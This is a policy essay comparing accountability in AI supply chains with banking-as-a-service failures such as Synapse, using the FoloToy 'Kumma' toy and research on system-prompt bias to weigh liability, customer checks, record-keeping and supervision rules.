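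The tax authority had used the system itself, so the regulator knew whom to pursue. This is less obvious when more companies are involved. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an "accountability horizon", a point in the chain beyond which a company cannot see who is involved or what they are doing. A supermarket may know which startup made its hiring tool but not which model the startup rents. The paper also shows that often no company has the power to control the system. Most proposed rules for algorithms assume that one does, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

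Engineers can also see a harm and still regard it as another team's concern. Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers for a 2023 study of AI supply chains. According to the summary in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), people took responsibility for the components they directly controlled and could overlook harms elsewhere in the chain. Better information alone would not fix this, because an engineer who knows that a toymaker uses her company's model may still think that child safety is the toymaker's job.

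According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), when something goes wrong, the company selling the product tends to blame a change in the model, the model provider tends to blame the way the seller used it, and the injured person goes from one support desk to the next. The paper calls this a "nobody's fault" environment. Synapse's customers were in a similar position, since Evolve blamed Synapse's ledger and the other banks blamed Evolve.

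### Hidden instructions

Companies can, for example, hide their instructions to a model from each other. The standing instructions, called the system prompt, may contain text from both the model provider and the wrapper company, and the user's message follows them. Each party usually sees only its own part.

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters where in this stack a piece of information appears. The researchers told a model whom it was talking to, such as a socialist or a Christian, either in the system prompt, where a wrapper company would put it, or in the user's message.

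The researchers used six commercial models from 2024 and 50 descriptions of people, covering race, religion, politics, health, union membership, sex and sexuality. For each audience, the model wrote about all 50 groups, and another program scored how negative each text was. The researchers then calculated how much the description of each group varied with the audience:

*bias for one group = most negative score − least negative score*

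If a model's descriptions of centrists scored 0.6 for one audience and 0.1 for another, the bias would be 0.5. The researchers averaged the bias over all the groups, then subtracted the average for user messages from the average for system prompts. A positive result means the audience's identity had a larger effect when it was in the system prompt than in a user message.

| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
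|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.127 (GPT-4o) |
| Google | 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) | 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

The gap was larger in each company's larger model and practically zero for GPT-4o-mini. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo", but when the user's message contained the same information, the model described centrists neutrally as people who value pragmatism.

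In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, on subjects such as healthcare, disaster relief and financial services. Neumann and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Four cases form six pairs, so swapping two neighbours reverses one pair and leaves five unchanged:

*tau = (5 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67*

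Gemini 1.5 Pro made this kind of swap in a scenario about organ transplants, where its second and third choices changed places depending on whether the system prompt or the user's message identified the user as Black. In five of the six models, all but Claude 3.5 Haiku, rankings moved further from the neutral version when the system prompt stated the user's identity than when the user's message did.

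These results are hard to attribute to position alone because the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message did not. Some of the gap may come from that extra instruction. The researchers also could not see the providers' own system prompts, so they tested the effect of one layer and not how several companies' instructions combine. All six models they tested are also now old.

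Still, one hidden sentence changed how these models described people and ranked their needs, whether because of its position or its wording. A startup that noticed age bias in its hiring tool would have to consider whether the bias came from its own instructions, the provider's, or the combination of the two. It could test the tool without its own instructions but not without the provider's.

### Explanations that pass through several companies

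Faults in an AI product are harder to trace than faults in a machine with separate parts. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, a 2026 paper on auditing AI supply chains, compares the components to ingredients in a soup, which cannot be picked out the way salad ingredients can.

An employer may nevertheless have to explain to an applicant why the tool rejected them. If the tool combines models from several companies, the employer may have to build its explanation from theirs. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins and colleagues studied a common type of explanation, which estimates how much the result would change if the applicant's details changed slightly. They proved a limit on how large the average squared error can become in a simple chain:

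*final error ≤ C^(d − 1) × error at the start + errors added along the way*

Here *d* is the number of models in the chain, and *C* depends on the models and on how accurately each company explains its own model. If *C* were 2, a chain of four models could multiply the initial error by up to eight. The formula gives a maximum, and the error might not grow at all if *C* were small.

The researchers also simulated chains of small artificial networks and compared the combined explanations with ones from someone who could test the whole system. The explanations diverged more as the chains became longer and each model drew on more suppliers. An applicant who followed the combined explanation would typically have had to change more to reverse the decision. The simulations did not use real hiring products, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. But even if every company answers honestly,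 the employer can give applicants bad advice.

### A map of the suppliers

Finding out which companies are in a chain is also difficult. Cen and colleagues tried to map the industry from public documents. Starting with 36 model providers, they ran Google searches for each month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract from more than 13,000 documents which organisations supplied, funded or worked with each other. After cleaning, the data contained 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. When they checked a random sample of 50 records by hand, 45 were correct and one listed a completed arrangement as a proposal. They could not verify the other four, in some cases because the page had disappeared.

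Some of the chains extend well past a provider's direct customers. According to the map, ByteDance reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, and IBM rented models from OpenAI for its own clients' applications. The map shows 852 organisations two steps downstream of OpenAI, but it includes supplies of every kind. That figure probably overstates how many used OpenAI's models, because a company two steps away might buy something unrelated from Microsoft. Even so, a list of OpenAI's customers would probably leave out many of the companies that depend on it.

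Connections on the map are also highly concentrated. Among companies with ties involving AI models, the best-connected 10% accounted for about 85% of the connections. These figures are based on publicly reported ties, not sales. Famous companies get more press coverage, and a search that starts with model providers will tend to find them at the centre.

About 80% of the ties appeared in only one document, and the map leaves out unreported private deals. A rejected job applicant could not use it to find out which model ranked them unless someone had announced the arrangement. The study does not test whether longer chains make companies less accountable, but it shows how much work an outsider has to do just to learn who is involved.

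### Five mechanisms in two industries

Banking and AI are most alike in that each company sees only part of what is happening. Evolve could see the cash, and Synapse could see whose it was supposed to be. In a hiring product, the model provider may see the messages, while only the supermarket sees who got the jobs. AI agents could make this worse. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes systems in which agents create further agents, and the chain can grow faster than anyone can trace it.

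Banks and AI providers lack information for different reasons, though. Evolve's contract entitled it to an accurate ledger, and the bank could have insisted on regular copies. A provider whose model runs on Bedrock has no access to the messages, partly because customers want to keep them private. Some ignorance in AI is still a choice, as when four of the five providers in PIRG's sign-up test did not ask what the supposed toymaker was building. Reed and colleagues explain that a company might prefer this because it can plausibly claim not to have known about a problem if it monitors very little, whereas careful monitoring may oblige it to act.

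**Relying on another company's promised check** carries over to AI just as clearly. Evolve relied on Synapse to keep the ledger. OpenAI relies on the startup for human review of a hiring tool's decisions, and the startup relies on the supermarket. Each promise makes it look as if someone is checking, and the company that receives it has less reason to check for itself. The promised check may be weaker in AI, because any mismatch between a ledger and the cash needs an explanation, while a promise to test a model "appropriately" could mean almost anything.

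**Revenue that grows with volume** gives the supplier a reason to tolerate a risky customer. Sponsor banks earned more as their app partners grew, and some came to depend on them. Model providers usually charge by the amount of text their models process, so they also earn more from heavily used products. An hour-long conversation between a child and a toy generates more revenue than a ten-minute one, and Kumma behaved worst in long conversations.

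Losing a large partner could have damaged a small bank, but a small toymaker's fees are trivial to a company like OpenAI, which suspended FoloToy within days of PIRG's report. Dependence on a customer's fees is therefore probably a weaker reason for leniency in AI, except with a provider's biggest customers. This is a judgement about incentives, since none of the supply-chain studies measured whether providers treat large customers more leniently.

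**Thinly funded middle companies** are a problem in both banking and AI for much the same reason. Renting the expensive part lets a company start with little money, so it may have little left to pay for testing or damages. Reed and colleagues note that the companies adapting a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer. Yet these companies prepare the model for the setting where harm occurs.

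When Synapse failed, its customers could not access their savings. Customers of a failed wrapper company would more often lose a service, which is usually less serious. The failure could still hurt people who had already suffered harm, because the company might be unable to compensate them and its logs might be lost.

The FDIC's trusted name misled many of Synapse's customers. For almost a century, Awrey writes, American banks have displayed the words "FDIC-Insured" or something similar to give depositors confidence. Strict rules, regular examinations, emergency lending and ultimately the US government back those words. An app that used them benefited from trust that other institutions had earned, even though the insurance did not cover the app's own failure.

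AI companies borrow names too, as FoloToy did when it advertised GPT models. A parent might assume from "powered by GPT" that OpenAI had approved the toy, but unlike in banking, there is no guarantee or insurance scheme to misunderstand. The evidence is also much better in banking, where many victims told the court that they had expected protection. With a hiring tool, a borrowed name may have no effect on applicants at all, because they often do not know that the tool exists.

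### Where the comparison fails

*Model providers do not need a licence like a bank's.* This considerably weakens the banking lesson in the United States. The Federal Reserve could require Evolve to get its approval before taking on new app partners, because it already supervised the bank. No US regulator has comparable control over which customers OpenAI accepts.

The difference is smaller in Europe. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which has some of the force of restricting a licence. In July 2026 Reed and colleagues expected the UK to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" to the financial sector by the end of the year. Designated companies would have to follow some of the same governance rules as banks. But the British scheme is meant to protect the financial system, so it would not protect a child from a dangerous toy.

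*Many AI harms cannot be counted the way missing money can.* People argued over how much Synapse's customers were owed and how much cash the banks held, but everyone could see that the two figures should have matched. A hiring tool has no equivalent total. Someone has to decide what a fair ranking would look like, then compare the results for many applicants. Neumann and her co-authors measured how rankings changed but deliberately did not judge which were right.

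This difference strengthens the warning from banking. If companies could lose track of customers' money, they can more easily overlook unfair decisions that never show up as a gap in the accounts. But the difference also weakens the most practical remedy, because nobody can reconcile an AI product every evening as they can a set of accounts. Some AI harms are easier to recognise without statistics, such as the teddy bear that PIRG's researchers found discussing sexual fetishes.

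*Sponsor banks were often small, while the leading model providers are large.* Their size strengthens the case for making them answer for compliance. A large provider can pay for monitoring, compensate victims and afford to lose a careless customer. The sponsor banks Evolve and Lineage were much less able to do these things.

A provider's size also makes some penalties less credible. Blue Ridge could leave banking-as-a-service, and its partners could look for another bank. But shutting down a leading model would disrupt thousands of products whose makers had done nothing wrong. Reed and colleagues warn that relying on a few cloud and model providers creates single points of failure. For the same reason, a regulator might hesitate to use its strongest power.

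*A wrapper company may be able to switch models quickly.* FoloToy's toys could already run on several companies' models when OpenAI suspended it. A financial app company that loses its sponsor bank usually needs another bank to accept it, and may have to move its customers' accounts. A bank's threat to leave is therefore more serious than a model provider's, although carrying it out can also leave customers unable to get to their money.

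The ease of switching models weakens the argument for relying on the model provider as gatekeeper. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues object that switching can be expensive, because a company may have to adapt its software, retrain its staff and evaluate the product again. That is true of a careful company, but a careless one may just change a setting and skip the tests. Losing access would then cost the careful company more, whereas a good penalty should cost the careless one more.

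A company can download an openly released model, run it on its own computers and never deal with the developer again. Banking-as-a-service had no equivalent, because a company without permission to take deposits had to work through a bank that had it. This difference does the most damage to the case for copying the banking rules. If providers of rented models became much stricter, some of the worst products might move to models that no provider monitors.

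Even so, many companies running an open model still rent their computers from a cloud platform, which could close their accounts. The company selling the product would also remain answerable under the laws that apply to sellers. Open models make it harder to put responsibility at the top of the chain but do not affect the case for putting it at the bottom.

### How much should the upstream company answer for?

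On one reading of the banking cases, the model provider must answer because it alone can cut off access. OpenAI suspended FoloToy without having to prove anything in court, and it acted faster than any regulator. The provider can also fix a fault in the model for every customer at once. Thompson's test counts omissions as well as acts, so a company with these powers contributes to the harm if it knows about a dangerous product and does nothing.

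"Alone" is too strong, because a cloud platform can also cut off a customer, and the provider controls access only to its own model. A provider that can withdraw its model also may not know when to do so.

On the other reading, a general-purpose supplier cannot answer for uses it does not choose. Reed and colleagues argue that putting the whole burden on any one company makes it liable for matters beyond its knowledge and control. They would keep the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible, while recognising that its suppliers also create risks. Microsoft, which sells AI models and cloud services, funded the research and would benefit from this division of responsibility. The argument is still a good one, since the division that would spare Microsoft from answering for a badly designed toy would also spare a startup from answering for a hidden fault in the model.

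Banks have the same difficulty with payments, because they do not choose what their customers buy and cannot know the purpose of every transfer. The Bank Secrecy Act therefore requires banks to run a monitoring programme, but does not require them to guarantee that no criminal will use an account.

That part of the banking lesson carries over well to AI. A model provider cannot see every use of its model, but it can ask new customers what they are building, test its own safeguards and warn customers about faults it has found. A provider that does none of this is partly to blame for what it doesn't know, so its ignorance is a poor excuse.

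The sponsor bank's broader responsibility for its partners carries over less well to AI. When an app company offers deposits through a bank, it is selling the bank's own regulated service, so the bank keeps its duties even if another company deals with the customers. A supermarket that rents an AI model to choose its staff is still doing its own hiring, and it has a duty not to discriminate whether or not it uses the model.

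## Which rules would make someone answer?

No single rule would have fixed the problems with both Synapse and the teddy bear Kumma. Synapse's customers most needed records that the banks could read without Synapse's help. For Kumma, the most useful rule would have required OpenAI to ask what FoloToy was building. Joint liability would give companies a reason to take such precautions before a regulator orders them to, but it could also shut out small companies or push them towards models that nobody monitors.

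### The cheapest way to prevent a harm

The best-known theory of who should pay for a harm comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* calls Calabresi's 1970 book the most important work in fifty years on the theory of tort, the law of civil claims for harm. Under Calabresi's theory, the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, should pay for it. This gives that party a reason to prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less than paying. Awrey thinks app and middleware companies will often be the cheapest cost avoiders in banking-as-a-service, because they are better than banks at building the systems that carry customers' records.

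Who is best placed to fix an AI product depends on the fault. FoloToy made Kumma much safer with about a week's work. But if a model favours younger applicants in every hiring tool built on it, its provider can correct the bias once, while a thousand startups would each have to work around it.

Sometimes two companies both need to act. In Kumma's case, FoloToy needed to limit the bear's topics, and OpenAI needed to make its safeguards last through a long conversation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can each reduce a risk, a rule that exposes only some of them to liability gives the others too little reason to do so.

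### A company with little to lose

Holding the cheapest cost avoider liable works only if it can pay. Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a company with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment as if it were $30,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. It therefore takes on too many risky activities and spends too little on making them safe.

Suppose a startup with $2 million in assets sells a product that has a 2% chance of causing $50 million of harm. A $200,000 fix would remove the risk.

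*expected harm = 2% × $50 million = $1 million*

*startup's expected loss = 2% × $2 million = $40,000*

The fix costs $200,000 and would prevent $1 million of harm on average, but it would save the startup only $40,000. The startup would save as much as it spent only if it had at least $10 million to lose.

Shavell found that the problem is milder when a company is liable only for carelessness. Suppose the startup has $12 million and the fix only halves the risk, from 2% to 1%. If the startup must pay for any harm it causes, the fix saves it 1% of $12 million, or $120,000, which is less than the price, so it won't buy the fix. If it must pay only when careless, and a court would accept the fix as reasonable care, buying the fix removes its liability entirely and saves it 2% of $12 million, or $240,000, which is worth the price. If the startup had only $2 million, it would not buy the fix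 under either rule.

The next table uses the original example but adds a model provider that can afford to pay. It assumes that a court finds the startup 90% at fault and the provider 10%, and that an insurer charges exactly the expected cost of claims.

| Rule | Startup's expected cost without the fix | Provider's expected cost without the fix | Who has reason to pay $200,000 for the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
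| Only the startup is liable | $40,000 | $0 | Nobody |
| Each pays its share of the fault | $40,000 | $100,000 | Nobody |
| Joint and several liability | $40,000 | $960,000 | Provider |
| Startup must insure the full $50 million, and the insurer can check for the fix | $1 million premium | $0 | Startup |

If damages are divided by fault, the two companies here would together expect to lose only $140,000, so they would not buy the fix even if they shared the cost. Under joint liability the provider expects to lose $960,000, so it has good reason to demand the fix or pay for it. An indemnity from the startup would not change this, since the startup has only $2 million to pay it with.

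### A duty the model provider could not pass on

The first rule would give model providers a non-delegable duty like a sponsor bank's, so that a provider would answer to a regulator for certain work regardless of its contracts. PIRG's R.J. Cross comes close to proposing this when she argues that providers should take more responsibility for the toys built on their models.

A broad rule would make the model provider responsible for every customer's compliance. A narrower rule could follow a voluntary guide from UC Berkeley, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025). The guide recommends that a company take responsibility for managing a risk if it has enough information or capability to do something useful about that risk, or substantially more than others in the supply chain.

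Under this principle, model developers would run the tests that require direct access to the model or its training data, look for and guard against foreseeable misuse, and tell their customers what they need to know. Companies building on the model would assess the risks of their own products, ask for more information when they need it, and report serious faults to the developer. A law could make these tasks binding and stop contracts from shifting them.

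The principle also covers companies that have the "opportunity to develop capability", so a provider that could easily find out what its customers are building would not escape responsibility by failing to ask.

The banking experience is discouraging for this rule, because Synapse's ledger was inaccurate even though Evolve already had non-delegable duties. A duty only helps if it covers the right task and someone checks that the company is doing it. The narrow version of the rule might have helped with Kumma. OpenAI already knew that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so the rule would have required it to work on the problem and warn customers such as toymakers.

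Blycha and colleagues argue that when part of an AI system fails, liability should fall on whoever controls that part. This is a strong argument against the broad duty, since OpenAI did not decide to put its model in a child's toy. But it supports the narrow duty, because OpenAI does control how it trains and tests its models. Blycha and colleagues also argue that recording a downstream company as the system's owner does not make that company responsible for parts it cannot control.

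The standard contracts for renting a model are hard to reconcile with that reasoning. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users, and that this can fail when the responsible party lacks practical control. A startup that accepts responsibility for a model it cannot inspect is in much the same position.

### Liability for the whole loss

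Joint and several liability has advocates in both industries. In banking, Awrey suggests that the FDIC, OCC and Federal Reserve write special liability rules for banks and their app partners. In the main example, a bank fails, and its customers cannot claim deposit insurance because someone broke the record-keeping rules. The bank, the app company and any middleware company would then be jointly and severally liable for the customers' losses. A second rule would give the customers the same priority as the failed bank's other uninsured depositors.

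Awrey would also make app and middleware companies liable more generally for harm from reasonably foreseeable failures within their control. Regulators could make liability depend on whether the app had advertised deposit insurance, since such ads are one reason customers expect protection.

Under the proposal, a bank, app or middleware company could escape liability if it reported serious breaches of the rules before any customer was harmed. This would give each company a reason to look for problems, whereas under ordinary liability it can be punished for finding them.

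The main example would not have helped Synapse's customers, because no bank failed. Under the broader rule, they could have claimed from any solvent company in the chain that was liable, even though Synapse itself had no money. The reporting protection might have mattered more. Eighteen months before the accounts froze, Evolve knew of large differences between its records and Synapse's. If it had reported them to the Federal Reserve to protect itself, examiners could have started asking questions then.

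But if the bank, the app and the middleware company all reported in time, none of them would be liable and the customers could still lose their money. A safer version would reduce a company's liability when it reported and remove that liability only if the company also took reasonable steps to prevent the loss.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. They base this partly on an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as jurors. Each participant read two of four stories in which AI contributed to harm, such as a scam using a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, and divided the fault among the victim, the AI, its user and the company that deployed it. The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to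 divide the fault again.

At first, 36% of participants put some of the blame on the AI. When they had to reassign that blame, some of it went to the victim or the user instead of the company in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The victim can lose money either way, because courts usually reduce damages by the victim's own share of fault, and a user may be too poor to pay.

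Joint liability solves only the second problem. Suppose jurors in a $100,000 case put 10% of the fault on the victim, 60% on a penniless scammer and 30% on the company. Under joint liability the company would pay $90,000 instead of $30,000, but the victim would still lose the $10,000 that jurors had shifted onto them.

Nguyen and colleagues also leave the division between the deploying company and the model's developer to contracts, reasoning that both are usually corporations that can negotiate. That argument is less convincing for a startup that accepts OpenAI's standard terms. The rule would have to include the model provider to produce the result in the $50 million example.

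It would probably have done little about Kumma directly. PIRG found the bear's faults without any child taking part, so no family had an injury to sue over. The risk of a later claim might still have led OpenAI to look more closely at a customer selling a talking bear.

The best objection is that a provider with 1% of the fault could end up paying nearly everything. Colorado's 2026 law instead divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault when someone sues under the state's discrimination law over a decision that an automated system materially influenced. This is fairer to a provider that did little wrong, but an injured person may go unpaid if the other company is bankrupt, and both companies may have too little reason to prevent the harm.

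*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points to a compromise from American environmental law. Each company that contributes to a polluted site is liable for part of the clean-up, and a company that thinks its part should be smaller has to prove it. In AI, this would put the burden of proof on the companies that hold the logs and test results rather than on a rejected job applicant who has neither. A bankrupt startup's share could still go unpaid, so lawmakers could impose full joint liability only on providers that had failed in a specific duty, such as warning customers about a known fault.

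### Checks on business customers

Banks must find out who their customers are, and several researchers want AI companies to do the same. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Egan and Heim argue the US government should require companies that rent out computing power to check customers who use it to develop advanced AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests similar checks on people seeking access to models with dangerous capabilities. AI developers could follow banks in asking for identity documents and investigating riskier customers more closely.

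These proposals mainly address dangerous misuse, but the method suits ordinary products too. A company that summarises invoices might only have to identify itself and describe its product. A toymaker might also have to submit results from hour-long test conversations, and a hiring startup might have to provide a test account. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes identity checks on all AI agents that take economically significant actions. It also outlines a lighter version limited to high-risk areas such as finance and healthcare, noting that banks already face stricter checks than coffee shops.

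This rule would have had the clearest effect on Kumma. OpenAI would have known that FoloToy made toys and could have asked for a long test conversation before approving the account. PIRG found the problem without special access, so a competent test probably would have found it too. The rule would have to apply to every provider, because FoloToy's bear could also run on Mistral's model.

A check at sign-up would have helped less with Synapse, because Evolve knew what Synapse did and the ledger went wrong while they were working together. The bank needed to keep checking, and so does a model provider whose customer starts with invoices and later sells a toy.

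Providers already have much of the technology for this kind of control. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring and controlling models in use and found that fifteen relied on technology that at least one major provider had in production. But Ansari rated them as ready only when the company running the model cooperates and the user is not especially skilled.

Even an imperfect check would catch careless companies like FoloToy, which advertised its bear openly, though dishonest customers would lie. The check would also make it harder for a provider to claim that it did not know what a customer was selling.

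### Records that trace a complaint

If a parent complains about something a toy said in January, someone needs to establish which model answered and what instructions it had. Shared records could work like this:

1. The wrapper company's software gives each answer a reference number.
2. The wrapper company records the product version, its standing instructions and any filters it applied.
3. The model provider records the same number, the exact model version and any instructions of its own.
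4. When someone complains, the companies match the numbers and see what each of them contributed.

Schnurr proposes parts of such a system for high-risk products under the EU AI Act. A company that sells such a product usually cannot see the logs of a model it rents. Schnurr would have model suppliers disclose which logs they keep and share the relevant ones when a customer suspects a risk. Suppliers would also tell customers about serious incidents in other products that use the same model. The industry could go further and create a common incident database, as aviation has.

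Of the six rules, this one would have helped Synapse's customers the most. The FDIC's dormant record-keeping proposal is based on the same basic idea, and its daily checks could have alerted Evolve to the mismatch much earlier. Finding it earlier might have kept the gap small, though the records would not have replaced missing money.

In Kumma's case, records would have shown immediately that OpenAI's model had produced the sexual conversations and Mistral's had produced the instructions for lighting a match. They could also have shown which model the bear used after OpenAI suspended FoloToy. But records help only after something has gone wrong, so they would not have prevented the first bad conversation.

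The main objection is privacy, because a permanent record of everything children tell their toys would itself be a serious risk. The companies could reduce that risk by deleting the conversations after a few weeks and keeping only the technical details for years. The reference number would still identify the model and instructions used, and an investigator could repeat the question if the provider had kept the old model available.

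This would be weaker evidence than the original conversation, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. That is probably acceptable for a toy, but a hiring tool needs fuller records, because an applicant who challenges a rejection months later will need the actual ranking.

### Supervision of the companies in the middle

It was doubtful whether American regulators could examine Synapse under the Bank Service Company Act, but a new law could give them that power directly. Reed and colleagues make a similar argument for AI, where regulators often supervise the bank or other business that uses a system but not the suppliers that create many of its risks. Reed and colleagues describe two ways to extend supervision to those suppliers.

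A regulator can influence suppliers through the firms it regulates. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms to ensure that their outsourcing suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator, and allow access to data and premises. These rules gave suppliers a reason to offer special terms for financial firms. A regulator could use similar rules to make a bank demand test results from its AI supplier, even if the supplier had no direct duty to provide them.

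A regulator can also supervise the supplier directly. Under the UK's critical third parties scheme, the Treasury can designate a company if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The company must then assess itself and undergo a review every year, and test how it would cope with various emergencies.

Direct supervision could have made a large difference at Synapse. Each bank could see its own cash but little of the other banks', while an examiner at Synapse could have compared its whole ledger with the cash at every bank. The examiner might not have made that comparison, though, since the American orders before the collapse were mostly about other problems. The British scheme might not have covered Synapse, because its failure was a disaster for its customers but did not threaten the financial system.

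The rule would have been less useful for Kumma. Neither news reports nor PIRG's findings identify a middle company that could have prevented the early conversations. Supervision makes more sense for a cloud platform that rents out many models or a large reseller whose customers the model provider cannot identify.

Reed and colleagues acknowledge that many suppliers are foreign, that their governments may object, and that rules from different countries could conflict. Regulators may also lack the expertise, so Reed and colleagues suggest that large AI providers could analyse some of the risks themselves. That would save regulators work but leave them relying on a supplier's account of its own faults, as the banks relied on Synapse. A regulator could at least repeat some of the tests or hire someone independent to do so.

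### Plans for losing a supplier

US regulators made Lineage and Thread plan how to end a major partnership in an orderly way. Schnurr thinks contracts along the AI chain should cover what happens when a supplier cannot or will not help. Barrett and colleagues list related questions for a company that withdraws an AI system, including which other systems depend on it, what data to keep, and how to move to a replacement. Their list also includes users' emotional attachment to the system, which is a concern with a companion toy.

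A useful plan would name a backup, identify who holds copies of the records, and set aside enough money to close the service properly. Evolve needed such a plan when it lost access to Synapse's dashboard. With recent records and a tested way to read them, the bank might have started paying customers within weeks instead of almost six months later. A plan would not have covered the shortfall, but many people would have regained access to part of their savings sooner.

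Kumma shows how a backup model can do harm. FoloToy could offer its customers several models, so OpenAI's suspension did not force it to stop selling. A plan for an AI product should therefore require the company to test the replacement model before using it. If a provider withdraws its model for safety reasons, the company should also have to tell the next provider why.

Testing a second model could be expensive for a small company, but not every product needs one. A toy can stop talking while its maker finds another model. A clinic can go back to writing its own notes for a week, as long as it still has its earlier notes. If people cannot safely do without a product, its maker would need a backup model that it had already tested.

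### What stricter rules would cost

Providers would probably refuse some small customers, especially under joint liability. Suppose the fix in the $50 million example leaves a 0.1% chance of the same harm. The startup can pay the first $2 million, so the provider's expected loss is:

*0.1% × $48 million = $48,000*

If the provider expected to earn $50,000 from the startup, this would take almost all of it before any other costs. The provider might turn away a startup that had done everything reasonable, while a large company with the same product would have no trouble getting access because it could pay for its own mistakes.

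Banking offers some evidence that gatekeepers withdraw under pressure. Blue Ridge left banking-as-a-service while it was under an order. Its exit shows that a gatekeeper may decide that supervising its partners isn't worth the trouble, though one bank's exit isn't enough to tell how many good apps disappeared along with the risky ones.

Checks on customers would also give more power to a handful of model providers. A provider could learn a startup's plans, delay its application for access, and sell a competing product in the meantime. Lawmakers could require providers to publish their criteria, give reasons for refusing a customer, and let an outside body review the decision. These requirements would be a small burden for a company the size of Google or OpenAI.

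The rules differ more in how much they reduce privacy, and the loss is greatest when a provider monitors every request. Ansari notes that watching how people use a model affects their privacy much more directly than watching how a company trains one. The rules about customers, testing and backup plans should therefore come before any rule that requires providers to read or keep more conversations.

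Openly released models are the hardest problem. If a provider insists on the $200,000 fix, the startup can download a model instead and go back to an expected loss of $40,000. Under stricter rules for rented models, a careless company could thus expect to save $160,000 by switching, and there might be no provider left to pay the victims.

Rules for the company selling the product would still apply after it switched models. Shavell (2005) considers requiring risky companies to buy liability insurance or hold a minimum amount of money. The second option is crude, because a $50 million minimum would exclude the startup even if it bought the fix. Shavell makes the same general criticism.

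Compulsory insurance is more promising. If the insurer could check for the fix, the startup would pay a premium of about $1 million without it and almost nothing with it, whichever model it used. If the insurer could not check, the startup would have even less reason to be careful, because it would no longer be risking its own $2 million. Insurance would therefore work better for a talking bear, which an insurer can buy and question for an hour, than for a hiring tool whose faults appear only across thousands of applicants.
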